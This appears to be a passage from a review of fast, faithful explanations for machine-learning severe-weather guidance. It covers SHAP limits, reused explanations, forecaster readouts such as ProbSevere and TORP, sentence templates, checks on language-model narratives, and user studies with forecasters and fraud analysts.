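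Decision trees violate this condition because their output jumps at each threshold. In the toy model, the output falls by 0.8 whether the cloud base rises across the threshold by 20 metres or by a centimetre, so no value of $L$ is large enough. Adding up many trees usually makes each jump smaller but doesn't remove it.

A tree model's Shapley values can be reused for another storm without error if both storms give the same result on every test in every tree. Reaching the same leaves is not enough. If the toy tree tests shear first, all storms with weak shear reach the same leaf, but the Shapley value for cloud base is +0.1 when the base is low and −0.1 when it is high. Two storms would rarely match on every test in a large forest, and TreeSHAP is so fast that there is little reason to reuse values.

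Neural networks are often smooth, but $L$ can be large. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) found that LIME and SHAP explanations of a neural network varied considerably between neighbouring cases, while those of a linear model were stable. Khan and colleagues also prove a weaker version of their result for models that are smooth for most pairs of nearby cases. Developers can estimate the share of such pairs from past storms, but the exceptions are likely to be storms near a sharp change in the model's output, where a forecaster may most need an explanation.

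### How retrieval systems decide what to reuse

*Explainable AI in Time-Sensitive Scenarios* (Russo, Metta and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called POEM that stores explanations of up to 5,000 images. Each explanation includes a small decision tree that imitates the classifier near that image. For a new image, POEM finds the closest stored one and checks that the classifier gives both the same label, that the new image lies in the region the stored explanation covers, and that both follow the same branch of the small tree. If any check fails, POEM tries the next closest image, and if no stored image passes, it computes a new explanation.

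POEM found a match for 96–99% of images in two collections with ten classes, but only 72–73% in a collection of letters with 26. Average times were under 20 seconds for the ten-class collections and 35 to 51 seconds for the letters, compared with roughly four to six minutes for the original method. Even a successful match took several seconds or more, because POEM generates new example images from the stored explanation. Increasing the store from 500 to 5,000 explanations raised the match rate for one classifier from 87% to 98%, but the average time also rose slightly, from 15.9 to 17.1 seconds.

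An unusual storm is the least likely to have a match, so a forecaster issuing warnings for it would have to wait for a new explanation, which takes longer than the average wait. Russo and colleagues tested their image maps by deleting important pixels, but that test doesn't measure how much a reused explanation differs from a newly computed one.

Anchors explains a prediction with a rule such as "strong shear and a low cloud base". *MAnchors* (2025) speeds this up by adapting a stored rule to the new case. The stored rule may mention a feature that the new case doesn't have, or it may not predict the model's output reliably enough. Adapting the rule takes longer than looking it up but reduces the mismatch.

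### Rules for expiry, similarity and labels

An explanation computed with a forecast should expire when a new forecast replaces it. If explanations take too long to recompute at every refresh, the program needs a rule for when to keep an old one. Rajkumar and colleagues' data-centre system computes a new explanation when the alarm score moves unusually far from its recent average, the inputs change unusually quickly, or the stored explanation reaches a maximum age. In a simulated 48-hour stream, this rule required new explanations at 8% of time steps for temperature and 5% for power.

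These rules still missed some events. On one public data set, the system computed a new explanation during 75% of the labelled events, compared with 53% when the same number of explanations were computed at fixed intervals. A rule based on the score alone would also miss opposing changes that leave the output the same, as in the two storms with a forecast of 0. Rajkumar and colleagues' input rule could catch some of these, but it averages the changes across all inputs, so a small but decisive change in one could go unnoticed. A storm program should therefore also check each important input separately.

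*Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems* (2026) proposes useful checks for explanations borrowed from stored cases. The stored case must be within a maximum distance of the new case and have the same prediction, and its explanation must meet a minimum fidelity score. If the explanation comes from an older version of the model, the program must verify it against the current version. If no stored case passes, the program returns nothing, which is safer than showing the closest case regardless.

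Developers can use past storms to set the maximum distance for borrowing an explanation. They compute a fresh explanation for each storm, compare it with the one the program would have borrowed, and tighten the limit until the signs of the leading inputs agree often enough. The distance should include every input the model relies on, each scaled by its usual variation so that cloud base in metres doesn't dominate. In tests of *Community HydroAgent*, changing the weights in the similarity score usually made little difference to later choices, but removing information sometimes changed which floods it retrieved and made forecasts worse.

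The label should state what the explanation describes:

| Stored item | Possible label |
|---|---|
| Attributions from an earlier refresh | "Explains the 18:18 forecast of 30%" |
| Effect curve | "Average effect in past storms" |
| Skill for a weather pattern | "Past accuracy on 34 similar days" |
| Borrowed explanation | "Explanation of a different storm", with its date and forecast |

Rajkumar and colleagues label reused explanations "cached event context", record their age and shrink the displayed values as the explanations get older. They acknowledge that no study of operators has shown that shrinking the values is enough to communicate age. A forecaster at a warning desk could easily take a shrinking bar to mean that rotation now matters less, so it would be safer to leave the values unchanged and show when they were computed.

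## Fixed readouts and fill-in sentences

Even an instant explanation takes time to read, and a template shortens that time by always putting the same kind of information in the same place. Filling the template's slots takes almost no time once the current storm's values are available. Templates lose fidelity mainly through omission, because an input without a slot is not shown, however much it mattered.

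### Building a template

Developers do the first two steps in advance, and the program does the rest at every refresh:

1. Choose the slots, usually by combining a ranking of the inputs with advice from experts.
2. Store a distribution for each input, such as its values in past storms that produced severe weather.
3. Fill each slot with the storm's current value.
4. Attach a label, such as "high", according to where the value falls in the stored distribution.
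5. Add a trend by comparing the value with earlier ones for the same storm.
6. Word the result, with names, units and sensible rounding.

The labels depend on which past storms the developers stored. Suppose half of past severe storms had wind shear above 20 metres per second, but only a tenth of all storms did. Shear of 20 metres per second would then be the median for severe storms but stronger than in 90% of storms overall. The program might label it "medium" if the developers stored only severe storms, or "extreme" if they stored all storms.

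A comparison with severe storms alone can also mislead. If moisture has much the same distribution in severe and ordinary storms, a value typical of severe storms is also typical of ordinary ones. Plotting both distributions would make this obvious but give the forecaster twice as much to read.

### Input values and contributions

A slot can hold an input's value, such as "shear: 43 knots", or its contribution, such as "shear: +5 percentage points". Values give context, and a forecaster can check them against radar, but they don't show which inputs influenced the model's forecast.

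In the toy tornado model, a low cloud base contributes three times as much when shear is strong as when it is weak. If shear goes from weak to strong while the cloud base stays equally low, a readout of values will show no trend for the cloud base, even though its contribution has tripled.

ProbSevere's labels have the same limitation. At Canton, where cloud-top growth accounted for about half of the 30% probability, CIMSS described the growth rate of 2% per minute as moderate. The sample readout in NOAA's file specification shows another storm with growth of 2.1% per minute, also labelled moderate, but its probability is only 11%. A forecaster can't tell from the word "moderate" whether growth accounts for half of a storm's probability or very little.

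CIMSS also drew the Canton contributions in a decision plot, for a case study rather than the live display. A line runs through the list of inputs, moving right at each one that raised the probability and left at each one that lowered it, by a distance proportional to the contribution in log-odds. The plot showed that cloud-top growth mattered about as much as the lightning rate.

### Three severe-weather displays

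ProbSevere's sample readout has 15 lines. The first gives the four probabilities, and the other 14 hold 22 input values. All five leading inputs for the Canton storm appear in the readout, but the most important one, the rate at which temperature falls with height near the ground, is on line 11. Estimated hail size, which was not among the five, is on line 2. Double-clicking a storm opens a time series of its probabilities, which shows when a probability jumped but not which input caused the jump.

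The sample readout omits some inputs that are in the data file. One is the intense convection probability, a neural network's satellite-based measure of storm intensity, which CIMSS considers the more important satellite input once a storm is mature. Another is the lifted condensation level, a standard estimate of cloud-base height. The sample is for the model that predicts any severe hazard, but a forecaster with only this readout could not look up the cloud-base value that mattered to the forecasters in Nevada.

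TORP, the Tornado Probability Algorithm, estimates the probability that each area of rotation on radar is a tornado. *The Tornado Probability Algorithm* (2023) describes it as a random forest trained on 166,145 examples from 2011 to 2016, of which 10.4% were tornadic. *The 2021 Hazardous Weather Testbed Experimental Warning Program Radar Convective Applications Experiment* (Sandmæl, Smith and colleagues, 2023) reports that TORP marks each detection with a triangle coloured by probability, whereas the older tornado algorithm listed its detections in a table that took up a lot of the screen. Hovering over a triangle opens a readout modelled on ProbSevere's.

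The readout lists inputs to the model, such as the strongest rotation nearby and the lowest correlation coefficient, a radar measurement that can drop when a tornado has lifted debris into the air. Some values have labels from low to extreme, based on the distributions of past severe-storm reports. Trend indicators show whether a value is changing.

Forecasters can choose which attributes TORP displays, and a slider hides detections below a chosen probability. The developers added the slider during the experiment because ground clutter and other bad data were producing many low-probability detections. These controls keep the screen clear, but different forecasters can end up hiding different information. A forecaster who switches off the debris measurement on a quiet day might forget to turn it back on before an outbreak.

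The third display belongs to the Warn-on-Forecast System, an experimental NOAA system that produces 18 parallel storm forecasts every half hour. Machine-learning models use these forecasts to estimate the chance that each predicted storm track will bring a tornado, severe hail or severe wind. For a 2022 experiment, Flora, Gallo and colleagues added a graphic that opened when a forecaster clicked on a track (*Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance*, 2024). It showed five inputs for the hazard, each plotted against its distribution in past storms that matched a severe-weather report.

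The developers picked the five inputs by combining several ranking methods with their own expertise. For each hazard, they used the same five for every storm and for both models that produced the probabilities, a logistic regression and a random forest. Forecasters could therefore learn the layout once and compare storms easily. But if the regression gave a storm 40% and the forest gave it 15%, both graphics would show the same inputs and values, and the forecaster couldn't tell from them why the probabilities differed.

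### What five slots leave out

Suppose a model's average probability is 0.05 and it gives a storm 0.30. The display has five fixed slots:

| Input | Contribution | Has a slot? |
|---|---|---|
| Radar rotation | +0.08 | Yes |
| Wind shear | +0.05 | Yes |
| Lightning rate | +0.02 | Yes |
| Cloud-base height | −0.01 | Yes |
| Hail size | 0 | Yes |
| Cloud-top growth | +0.09 | No |
| Fall of temperature with height | +0.02 | No |

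Slot coverage is the displayed inputs' share of the total contribution, the measure of omission used earlier. If $D$ is the set of displayed inputs,

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\sum_{i\in D}|\phi_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\phi_i|}=\frac{0.16}{0.27}\approx 59\%$$

The display leaves out the input that raised the forecast the most. A forecaster who saw the five contributions would conclude that rotation was the main reason for the high probability and check the radar, although the satellite image would be more useful. If the slots held only values, the forecaster would not even know that something was missing.

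When the slots hold contributions, an extra line for "all other inputs" can show the gap. The five contributions shown add up to +0.14, so this line would read +0.11. It can miss the gap when the hidden contributions cancel. If the two inputs without slots had contributed +0.09 and −0.09, the line would read zero, although coverage would be only 47%. Displaying the coverage as well would prevent that mistake.

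Developers can also measure coverage for a display that shows only values by computing attributions for past storms. It would help to report how often the input with the largest contribution has no slot, with separate figures for tornadic storms, as for a trained explainer.

### Fixed, storm-specific and mixed sets

Changing which inputs fill the five slots makes a large difference in the example:

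| Set | Inputs shown | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Rotation, shear, lightning, cloud base, hail size | 59% |
| Storm-specific | Cloud-top growth, rotation, shear, lightning, fall of temperature with height | 96% |
| Mixed | Always rotation, shear and cloud base, plus cloud-top growth and lightning for this storm | 93% |

A storm-specific set always contains the largest contributions, but the program has to compute attributions at every refresh, which takes milliseconds for most tree models and longer for others. The layout is also less stable. Two inputs in the example tie at +0.02, so if only one fit, tiny changes could swap them every two minutes. The program could avoid this by replacing an input only when another input's contribution is larger by a set margin.

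Forecasters may also learn less from an input's absence than they expect. The storm-specific set leaves out the cloud base, so a forecaster worried about it would know only that its contribution was no larger than 0.02 in either direction, not whether it raised or lowered the probability. The mixed set shows that the cloud base lowered the probability by one percentage point, but its coverage is three points lower.

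When Flora and colleagues showed participants a picture of both designs, storm-specific inputs were the most common preference, and one participant suggested combining two or three inputs from each. A mixed set seems best for warnings. The fixed slots can show the inputs that forecasters routinely weigh themselves and so risk counting twice, and the other slots can show whatever is unusual about the storm.

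### Sentence templates

A program can put the same information into sentences. For the example storm, it might produce: "The model gives this storm a 30% chance of severe weather, 25 points above average. Cloud-top growth (+9) and rotation (+8) raised it most. These two inputs make up 63% of the total contribution."

The program selects the largest contributions, chooses "raised" or "lowered" from the sign, and inserts the numbers. To avoid misleading wording, it should write "mainly because of" only when the named inputs account for most of the total, and call two inputs "about equal" when their contributions differ by less than the calculation error. It should also mention the largest opposing contribution if it is sizable. Otherwise, a sentence about a storm like the one in Nevada might list only the inputs that raised the probability.

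Developers can test every branch of a sentence template before using it, and the same numbers always produce the same sentence. But a mistake in the fixed text repeats for every storm. NOAA's sample readout gives the storm's liquid water in grams per square metre, while the list of inputs in the same document uses kilograms. An experienced forecaster would probably notice, but if the live display had the same error, the liquid water figure would always be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

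Some researchers also learn the rules behind the wording from data. At OSMER, a regional weather service in Italy, experts study the output of several neural networks, then label the forecast map and write the bulletin's sentences. *Explaining Weather Bulletins via ILP* (2026) proposes a tool called SERGIO that could take over this last stage. It uses inductive logic programming, which finds if-then rules that fit past examples. In earlier work by the same team, such rules predicted rainfall about as well as standard machine-learning methods, even with fairly little data. A forecaster can read a rule directly, but a separately learned rule can give a good reason for rain without describing how the neural networks reached their prediction, which would make it an explanation of a substituted target.

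### When a language model writes the sentence

A large language model can turn a table of contributions into more natural prose than a template. It can also change the content. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested this on predictions about credit, employment and education. They gave five language models the three largest SHAP values for each of 400 people, along with the person's data, and asked for an explanation of the unfavourable decision. They then checked whether each explanation had the right input values, the right direction for each input and the right order of importance:

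| Language model | Values correct | Signs correct | Ranks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

If weather narratives matched the best sign accuracy for each of three inputs, and the errors were independent, about 4% of narratives would contain a wrong sign. With 30 storms on the screen, that is roughly one wrong narrative per refresh. A sentence template would make no sign errors if its code were correct.

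Most of the sign errors (86%) presented an input that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. In the employment data, one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience indicates stability and commitment.

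The smaller models also gave causes that the numbers did not support. For a third of the students, all three of the largest contributions pointed towards passing. Ministral and Mistral Large still gave reasons for failure, and their explanations for some students who had never failed a class mentioned past difficulties. GPT-4o mini sometimes replaced an employee's actual value with a more typical one and based its explanation on that. Three of the models occasionally cited a student's poor or good health as a cause, although the prompt stated that the prediction had not used health.

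This tendency could hide what a forecaster needs to learn. For example, the severe-wind model responds weakly to downdrafts, and a language model might "correct" this by writing that a strong downdraft had raised the probability. The sentence would make meteorological sense, so the forecaster would not find out about the weakness.

### Checking the words against the numbers

A program can catch many of these errors. A second language model, which isn't shown the table, extracts each input's value, sign and rank from the narrative. Ordinary code then compares them with the table.

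*How good is my story?* (2024) tested this kind of check for signs and ranks. When the researchers scrambled the explanations, the check flagged all of them. It also flagged 8 of 60 unscrambled narratives, and 7 of those contained a mistake or wording too vague to interpret. Van den Bulck and colleagues manually reviewed 100 extractions by a newer model and found 94 completely correct.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) used the check to repair narratives. For 100 narratives, each describing four inputs, the checker reported which inputs had errors, and a language model revised the text up to twice. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the number of narratives flagged as unfaithful fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two.

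Their checker reported errors by filling in a template with the input's name and the type of error. In a second version, a program added instructions for fixing each error, and in a third, a language model rewrote those instructions more concisely. The second version left 8 unfaithful narratives and the third left 9, so the extra language model brought no clear benefit.

Asking for smoother prose left more narratives unfaithful. When He and Martens added a language model to suggest improvements in flow, 25 to 28 of the 100 narratives were still unfaithful at the end. The added model sometimes recommended grouping similar inputs, which broke the order of importance, or reversing an effect to fit common sense. In one of the original narratives, the writer had described a lack of family support as hurting a student's chances, although in the predictive model it had helped.

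Each check and revision also adds to the wait. If every call to a language model took five seconds, writing a narrative, revising it twice and checking all three versions would take 30 seconds, a quarter of the time between ProbSevere's refreshes. A template takes a tiny fraction of a second. A warning display could show the template's sentence immediately and replace it only if a narrative passed the check before the next refresh. The wait would hardly matter for an outlook issued hours ahead.

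The check covers only what is in the table. A narrative could give the right value, sign and rank for wind shear and then add that an approaching front was strengthening the shear, even though the model had no information about fronts. Developers can reduce this risk by forbidding causes that are not in the table, but they would need another test to enforce it.

### The University of Virginia test

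Higgins, Mamalakis and Agarwal (2026) show in *SynopticBench* how hard such errors are to detect when the text describes a map. They paired each of 1.37 million forecast discussions, written by National Weather Service forecasters for 117 locations, with a map from a global weather model. They then asked vision-language models to write the discussion from the map.

Their score, called SPACE, compares the pressure systems in the generated text with those in the forecaster's text:

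$$\text{SPACE}=s_m\times r_c$$

The coverage ratio $r_c$ is the share of mentioned systems that have a counterpart in a related location in the other text. The match score $s_m$ measures how closely the balance of high and low pressure among those systems matches between the two texts. In one case, half the systems had a counterpart and all of those were highs in both texts, so the overall score, $r_c \times s_m$, was 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

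For individual locations, the four models that Higgins and colleagues trained further on forecast discussions scored 0.22 to 0.26. A discussion chosen at random from the same location and month in an earlier year scored 0.20, as did Gemini 3.1 Pro without extra training. When the researchers pooled all the locations for each forecast, the random discussions scored 0.68, higher than every model.

In one case, a model described a trough of low pressure over the southeastern United States where the forecaster had described a ridge of high pressure. SPACE scored the model's description zero. The usual measures of text similarity scored it about the same as a correct discussion, because they mostly compare wording. The model also mentioned an inch of snow, which could not have come from the map. SPACE did not penalise this because the test covered only pressure systems.

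The benchmark tests whether text describes a weather map correctly, not whether it explains why a storm model gave a certain probability. Describing contributions listed in a table is easier than describing a map, but how the text is scored matters for both tasks. Higgins argues in UVA Research News' *Can AI Explain the Weather?* (2026) that plausible language is not enough, because the right features also have to be in the right place. For a storm explanation, developers should check the sign and value of each contribution instead of comparing the wording with a reference answer.

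### Faithful sentences about bad data

Even a perfectly faithful narrative can mislead if the forecast rests on faulty inputs. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, studied a model that predicts a household's weekly electricity use. Two language models wrote explanations from its SHAP values and also acted as the readers. The results therefore show how language models react to explanations, and people may react differently.

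Reading a narrative did not make the readers more accurate at judging how large the forecast's error was. Their average confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.95 on a five-point scale with the correct narrative, and to 3.90 with a narrative about a different week. The difference in confidence between the two narratives could easily be due to chance.

Lukassen and colleagues then corrupted the input data, for example by making recent use unusually low in winter, and asked the readers to identify unreliable forecasts. The readers caught 30% of the corrupted cases without a narrative and 15% with one. The narratives described the SHAP values faithfully, so checking them against the table would have found no errors, but they made the odd inputs sound normal.

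Fixed readouts could cause a similar problem. Sandmæl and colleagues report that errors in radar velocity, including some caused by large hail, can give a false detection a high tornado probability. TORP's readout might then label the false rotation "extreme", making the detection look more convincing. Lukassen and colleagues suggest putting a separate warning about unusual inputs before the explanation. A storm template could reserve its first slot for a warning such as "Radar velocity may be wrong", shown only when a data-quality test fails.

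## What forecasters do with quick explanations

From 2 May to 3 June 2022, forecasters tried out the Warn-on-Forecast graphic on live weather. The graphic shows five fixed inputs for each storm track. Flora and colleagues ran the trial online as part of an annual NOAA experiment in which NWS forecasters, researchers and others test new tools.

### The 2022 outlook experiment

Each day, two groups forecast the same weather, each with two NWS forecasters and four to six other participants, many of whom knew severe weather well from research or model development. Both groups could use the standard Warn-on-Forecast products and any other weather information online. One group also had the machine-learning probabilities and could click on a storm track to open the explanation graphic. Flora and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random and had them switch groups during the week.

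The participants drew maps of the probability of tornadoes, severe hail and severe wind for two one-hour periods. They had an hour to draw a first version and another hour to update it. They therefore used the graphic under much less time pressure than a warning forecaster, who has a few minutes.

The NWS forecasters with the guidance drew better outlooks than those without it. One score measures how well the probabilities separated places with severe weather from places without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The forecasters with the guidance scored 0.91 for hail, 0.90 for wind and 0.83 for tornadoes. On a stricter score that leaves out correct forecasts of no severe weather, they beat the forecasters without the guidance by 20–25% for hail and wind. The gap for tornadoes was over 50%, but the experiment included only 70 tornado reports. Participants also rated the previous day's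 outlooks on a five-point scale, and they rated those drawn with the guidance significantly higher.

The guidance made some outlooks larger and others smaller. On 3 May the standard products showed only a weak wind signal in northwest Ohio, but the machine-learning probabilities highlighted the area. The NWS forecasters who saw them included the area in their outlooks, and damaging winds followed. On 26 May one forecaster with the guidance drew a small, well-placed area. The outlooks of NWS forecasters without the guidance covered six times as much ground that day as those of NWS forecasters with it.

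Both groups used the same website, and only an honour system, backed by frequent reminders, kept the control group away from the guidance. If some of its members looked anyway, that probably narrowed the gap between the groups, so it is unlikely to explain why the guidance group did better.

Although the guidance group produced better outlooks, both groups reported similar confidence before they knew how their forecasts had turned out, and the difference was not significant. The guidance group also reported viewing more of the standard products, often choosing "11–15" or "16 or more" on the survey, while the control group mostly chose 10 or fewer. Flora and colleagues had expected the opposite, because the probabilities already summarise many of those products. They suggest that when the guidance highlighted an unexpected area, people opened other products to check it. The counts are rough,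 since participants estimated them from memory and may have counted several versions of one product separately.

These results don't show whether the explanation graphic helped, because everyone who had it also had the probabilities. The probabilities are the more obvious reason for the better outlooks, and the extra products may also have contributed. Isolating the graphic's effect would have required a third group with the probabilities but no graphic.

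### What participants said about the graphic

Participants reported using the graphic in 104 of 122 survey responses. This figure probably overstates its role, because many participants said they had barely used it or not used it at all. They were unfamiliar with it and unsure how it should change their outlooks.

Participants who said the graphic had raised their confidence often explained that they now understood the model's inputs better. Others said it contributed to information overload, and many were neutral about its effect on their confidence. Most participants still rated the graphic at least "somewhat useful" for every hazard, though its ratings were slightly lower than those for the probabilities themselves.

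The difficulty may have arisen partly because the graphic showed the inputs' values rather than their contributions. The mixed response is therefore evidence only about this quick readout, and a display of contributions might do better or worse.

### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

An older experiment in fraud detection did include the missing comparison. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, asked three professional fraud analysts to review payments to an online retailer. They chose payments that the fraud model was unsure about, half of them fraudulent. The analysts worked first from the payment details alone, then with the model's score as well, and finally with the score and an explanation. Each explanation listed the six largest contributions according to LIME, SHAP or tree interpreter, in the same format.

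| What the analysts saw | Payments | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 |
| Details, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 |
| Details, score and tree interpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 |

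With the score alone, the analysts decided 15 seconds faster, but their accuracy fell from 62% to 51%, about the same as a coin toss. This drop was significant only at the 10% level, which is looser than the usual 5%. Adding an explanation seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy, although the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

Analysts took about one second longer per decision with SHAP than with the score alone, and about six seconds longer with LIME, but neither difference was significant. (Jesus and colleagues write that all three methods were slower than the score alone, but tree interpreter was slightly faster in their figures.) One extra second is hardly enough to read six contributions carefully. The analysts may have glanced at the top of the list, or the list may have saved them time elsewhere by pointing them to the right payment details.

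These results may not apply to warning offices. All three analysts went through the stages in the same order, so some of the speed-up could have come from practice. The experiment also used only payments with scores near the decision threshold, where the score carries little information. A tornado probability of 60% is much more informative to a forecaster, which may be why guidance improved the outlooks in Flora and colleagues' experiment while the score worsened the fraud analysts' performance.

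The analysts' opinions were also a poor guide to fidelity. They rated tree interpreter most positively and decided fastest with it, even though its attributions depend on the order of the tests in each tree. On average, only about half of the six inputs it listed were also in SHAP's list. An office that chose the explanation method its forecasters liked best could easily choose the less faithful one.

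### Faster tornado warnings?

The 2021 evaluation of TORP, the tornado algorithm with a hover-over readout, came closer to the pace of a warning desk. Sandmæl and colleagues worked with 16 NWS forecasters and two from the US Air Force, six at a time over three separate weeks. The NWS forecasters had between 2 and 29 years of warning experience. Participants worked in pairs on live storms and on past storms replayed in real time, while a facilitator encouraged them to talk through what they saw.

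The forecasters thought TORP helped them decide quickly. They used the colours of its symbols to choose which storm to examine first, which was especially helpful in busy situations. All but one of the 18 said it raised their confidence in warning situations. In surveys after each case, forecasters answered 71% of the time that it had increased the lead time of tornado warnings. Several said that when TORP's output supported their reasoning, they would not need to wait for one more radar scan.

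One forecaster missed a weak tornado early in a replayed line of storms, then noticed that TORP had given it a high probability compared with the other areas of rotation. When a new area reached 40–45%, the forecaster issued a warning, and a tornado formed 10 to 12 minutes later. Learning what the probability meant for that kind of storm helped the forecaster, who didn't mention the inputs in the readout when describing the case.

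Sandmæl and colleagues wanted ideas for improving the software, so they chose a flexible evaluation without a control group. The 71% therefore measures opinion. Forecasters without TORP might have warned just as early on some of these storms, and a tool that encourages people to warn one scan sooner could also produce more false alarms. Forecasters may also have judged TORP generously if they were comparing it with the older tornado algorithm. Most of those who had ever used that algorithm said they now rarely or never did, and some called it useless.

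The forecasters liked being able to open the readout only when they needed it, but they said it had to be well organised for quick use and showed too many items by default. They wanted to start with a short list of commonly used items and add others themselves, so the developers shortened the default list for the third week. The forecasters also asked for additions, including exact percentiles beside labels such as "high" and graphs of longer trends. They seem to have objected less to the amount of information available than to having to remove what they didn't need before they could work.

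The experiment also tested a second algorithm, which detects rotation without machine learning and used slightly different colours. When the two symbols for the same rotation suggested different levels of threat, one forecaster stopped to work out why, despite knowing that the two algorithms displayed different things. Sandmæl and colleagues caution that such a pause could delay a warning.

### Tools that take interpretation

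Earlier experiments at the same NOAA testbed suggest that forecasters avoid tools that leave too much interpretation to them. *Creation and Use of Automated Storm-Based Probabilistic Hazard Information* (Calhoun, Satrio and colleagues, 2025) reviews trials from 2014 to 2017 in which forecasters drew the likely path of a hazard and assigned it probabilities. For severe storms, an early version of ProbSevere suggested an outline and a probability. The tornado algorithms gave neither, so forecasters had to interpret the output themselves, and they made limited use of it. TORP later provided the missing tornado guidance.

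Those tornado algorithms were detection aids, not explanations of a model, but the same problem could affect a list of attributions, which a forecaster must translate into a decision about the storm. "Cloud base: −8 points" is easier to interpret if the forecaster has already asked whether the model accounted for the high cloud base. Otherwise, the forecaster has to work out how the number should affect the decision, if at all.

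A Korean study found a similar reluctance about attribution maps. For *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) worked with Korea's meteorological research institute for about a year to learn what users wanted to know about a neural network that predicts rain up to six hours ahead. The users asked how well the model performs in different kinds of rain, why it gives a particular forecast, and how confident it is. Kim and colleagues designed a panel for each question. To explain particular forecasts, they compared several attribution methods with a deletion test and chose integrated gradients, which performed best.

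Four forecasters at the Korea Meteorological Administration then compared three prototypes. They trusted the forecasts more when explanations accompanied them, at least partly because of the panels on past performance and confidence. They found the attribution maps hard to understand. They thought they were unlikely to use either the maps or the confidence panel in practice, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the effort of interpreting the panels when decisions have to be quick.

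The study had only four participants and no timed decisions, so it can't show how common this reaction would be. It does show that forecasters may be unable to use an explanation even when its fidelity score is good. One difficulty was that the model used only radar images, the location and the date, so its maps mostly traced the sideways movement of rain and gave little indication of why the rain would grow or fade. In one case the map highlighted the edge of the radar's range, probably because the rain was arriving from beyond it. A forecaster could lose seconds looking for a meteorological reason for that highlighting.

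### The same inputs or different ones

The largest group of participants in Flora and colleagues' survey preferred storm-specific inputs, and the next largest had no preference. But participants had used only the version with fixed inputs, and some wanted to see the storm-specific version during a real event before choosing. Their answers therefore show which idea appealed to them, but don't establish which display would help them more.

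One participant would want the fixed inputs where severe wind is common and the storm-specific ones where it is rare. This makes sense because a forecaster in a windy region has probably learned which measurements matter there. In an unfamiliar situation, the forecaster may not know which measurements matter, and a fixed list might omit them.

The fraud experiment adds a reason to avoid explanations that keep citing the same inputs. LIME used only 34 of the 111 available inputs across all its explanations, and its most common input appeared in about 90% of them. Tree interpreter used 107 inputs, and its most common one appeared in 45%. The analysts rated LIME significantly worse than the other two methods when asked whether the explanation had helped them decide faster. Jesus and colleagues think the repetition probably caused the lower rating.

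However, LIME's lists weren't a fair test of fixed slots. The display sorted inputs by the size of their contributions, so the same input could appear in a different row each time. The analysts got repetitive content without knowing where to look, which is the main benefit of a fixed layout. TORP's forecasters, who asked for a short standard list with optional extras, seem to have valued that benefit.

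### When trust rises too easily

A quick explanation could also make forecasters trust a model too much. Flora and colleagues raise this possibility about the guidance itself. Their participants were eager to try new tools, and earlier research outside weather forecasting had found that novices are especially likely to over-trust them. But whenever the NWS forecasters with the guidance did badly, those without it did badly too, which suggests that the guidance rarely misled people who would otherwise have forecast well.

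*Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (Cains, Wirz and colleagues, 2024) reports on 16 interviews in which NWS forecasters heard descriptions of experimental guidance and said which details made it more or less trustworthy. Seven of the forecasters reviewed a model that predicts severe hail. Five said that seeing its list of inputs raised their trust, partly because they would have used similar variables themselves. The other two said the list made no difference because they still did not know how sensitive the model was to each input.

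Those two had the stronger argument, because a list of familiar inputs shows that the model could be using sensible information, but not that it did so for a particular storm. The five forecasters may still have been right to trust the model a little more, since a list of odd inputs would have been a bad sign. But such a list may raise trust in every forecast equally, including the wrong ones. A more useful explanation would raise trust when the model is right and lower it when the model is wrong. To test for this, researchers would have to include storms for which the model's probability is badly wrong and count how often forecasters reject it.

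### More training or fewer explanations

Two changes could plausibly get forecasters to use explanations more and feel less overloaded by them. One is to train forecasters with explanations until they can read them quickly. The other is to show an explanation only when the model's output surprises the forecaster, because an explanation that confirms what the forecaster already thinks takes time to read without changing their mind.

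The interviews support both. Before each one, Cains and colleagues asked the forecaster to rate 20 features of new guidance twice, once for learning about it and once for using it on shift. In both settings, at least half of the forecasters called it essential to know the input variables, be able to see the input values behind an output, and know how the guidance tends to fail. They also wanted to study its predictions for past cases, but mainly while learning. The survey also asked about seeing which information was most important to the model's output, for example in a ranking of inputs or an attribution map. Cains and colleagues do not report this among the features that at least half called essential.

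One forecaster wanted to learn during "preseason training" how the probabilities were derived, and did not expect to look this up on the day of a severe event. Another saw the model predict a supercell behind a line of storms, where it seemed out of place, and wanted to see the inputs to check the relevant ones. A third thought that knowing which measurements the model had already taken into account would save time, because forecasters would not have to check them all separately.

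Several of the other studies suggest that training matters. Participants in the 2022 experiment had at most two or three days with the guidance, and the few who used it on more than one day said that the repeated use had increased their confidence in it. Many forecasters who used TORP became more tolerant of its false alarms once they understood how it reacts to bad radar data. When NWS offices later used automated hazard probabilities during real storms, forecasters told Calhoun and colleagues that they had too little time to explore the tool while issuing warnings. One of their most frequent requests was for a way to replay past events.

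Most of this evidence, however, concerns learning to use a model's probabilities. None of these studies trained forecasters to read attributions and then tested whether they became faster or made better decisions. Training might also do little to resolve the Korean forecasters' complaint if their maps would take too much effort to interpret even with practice.

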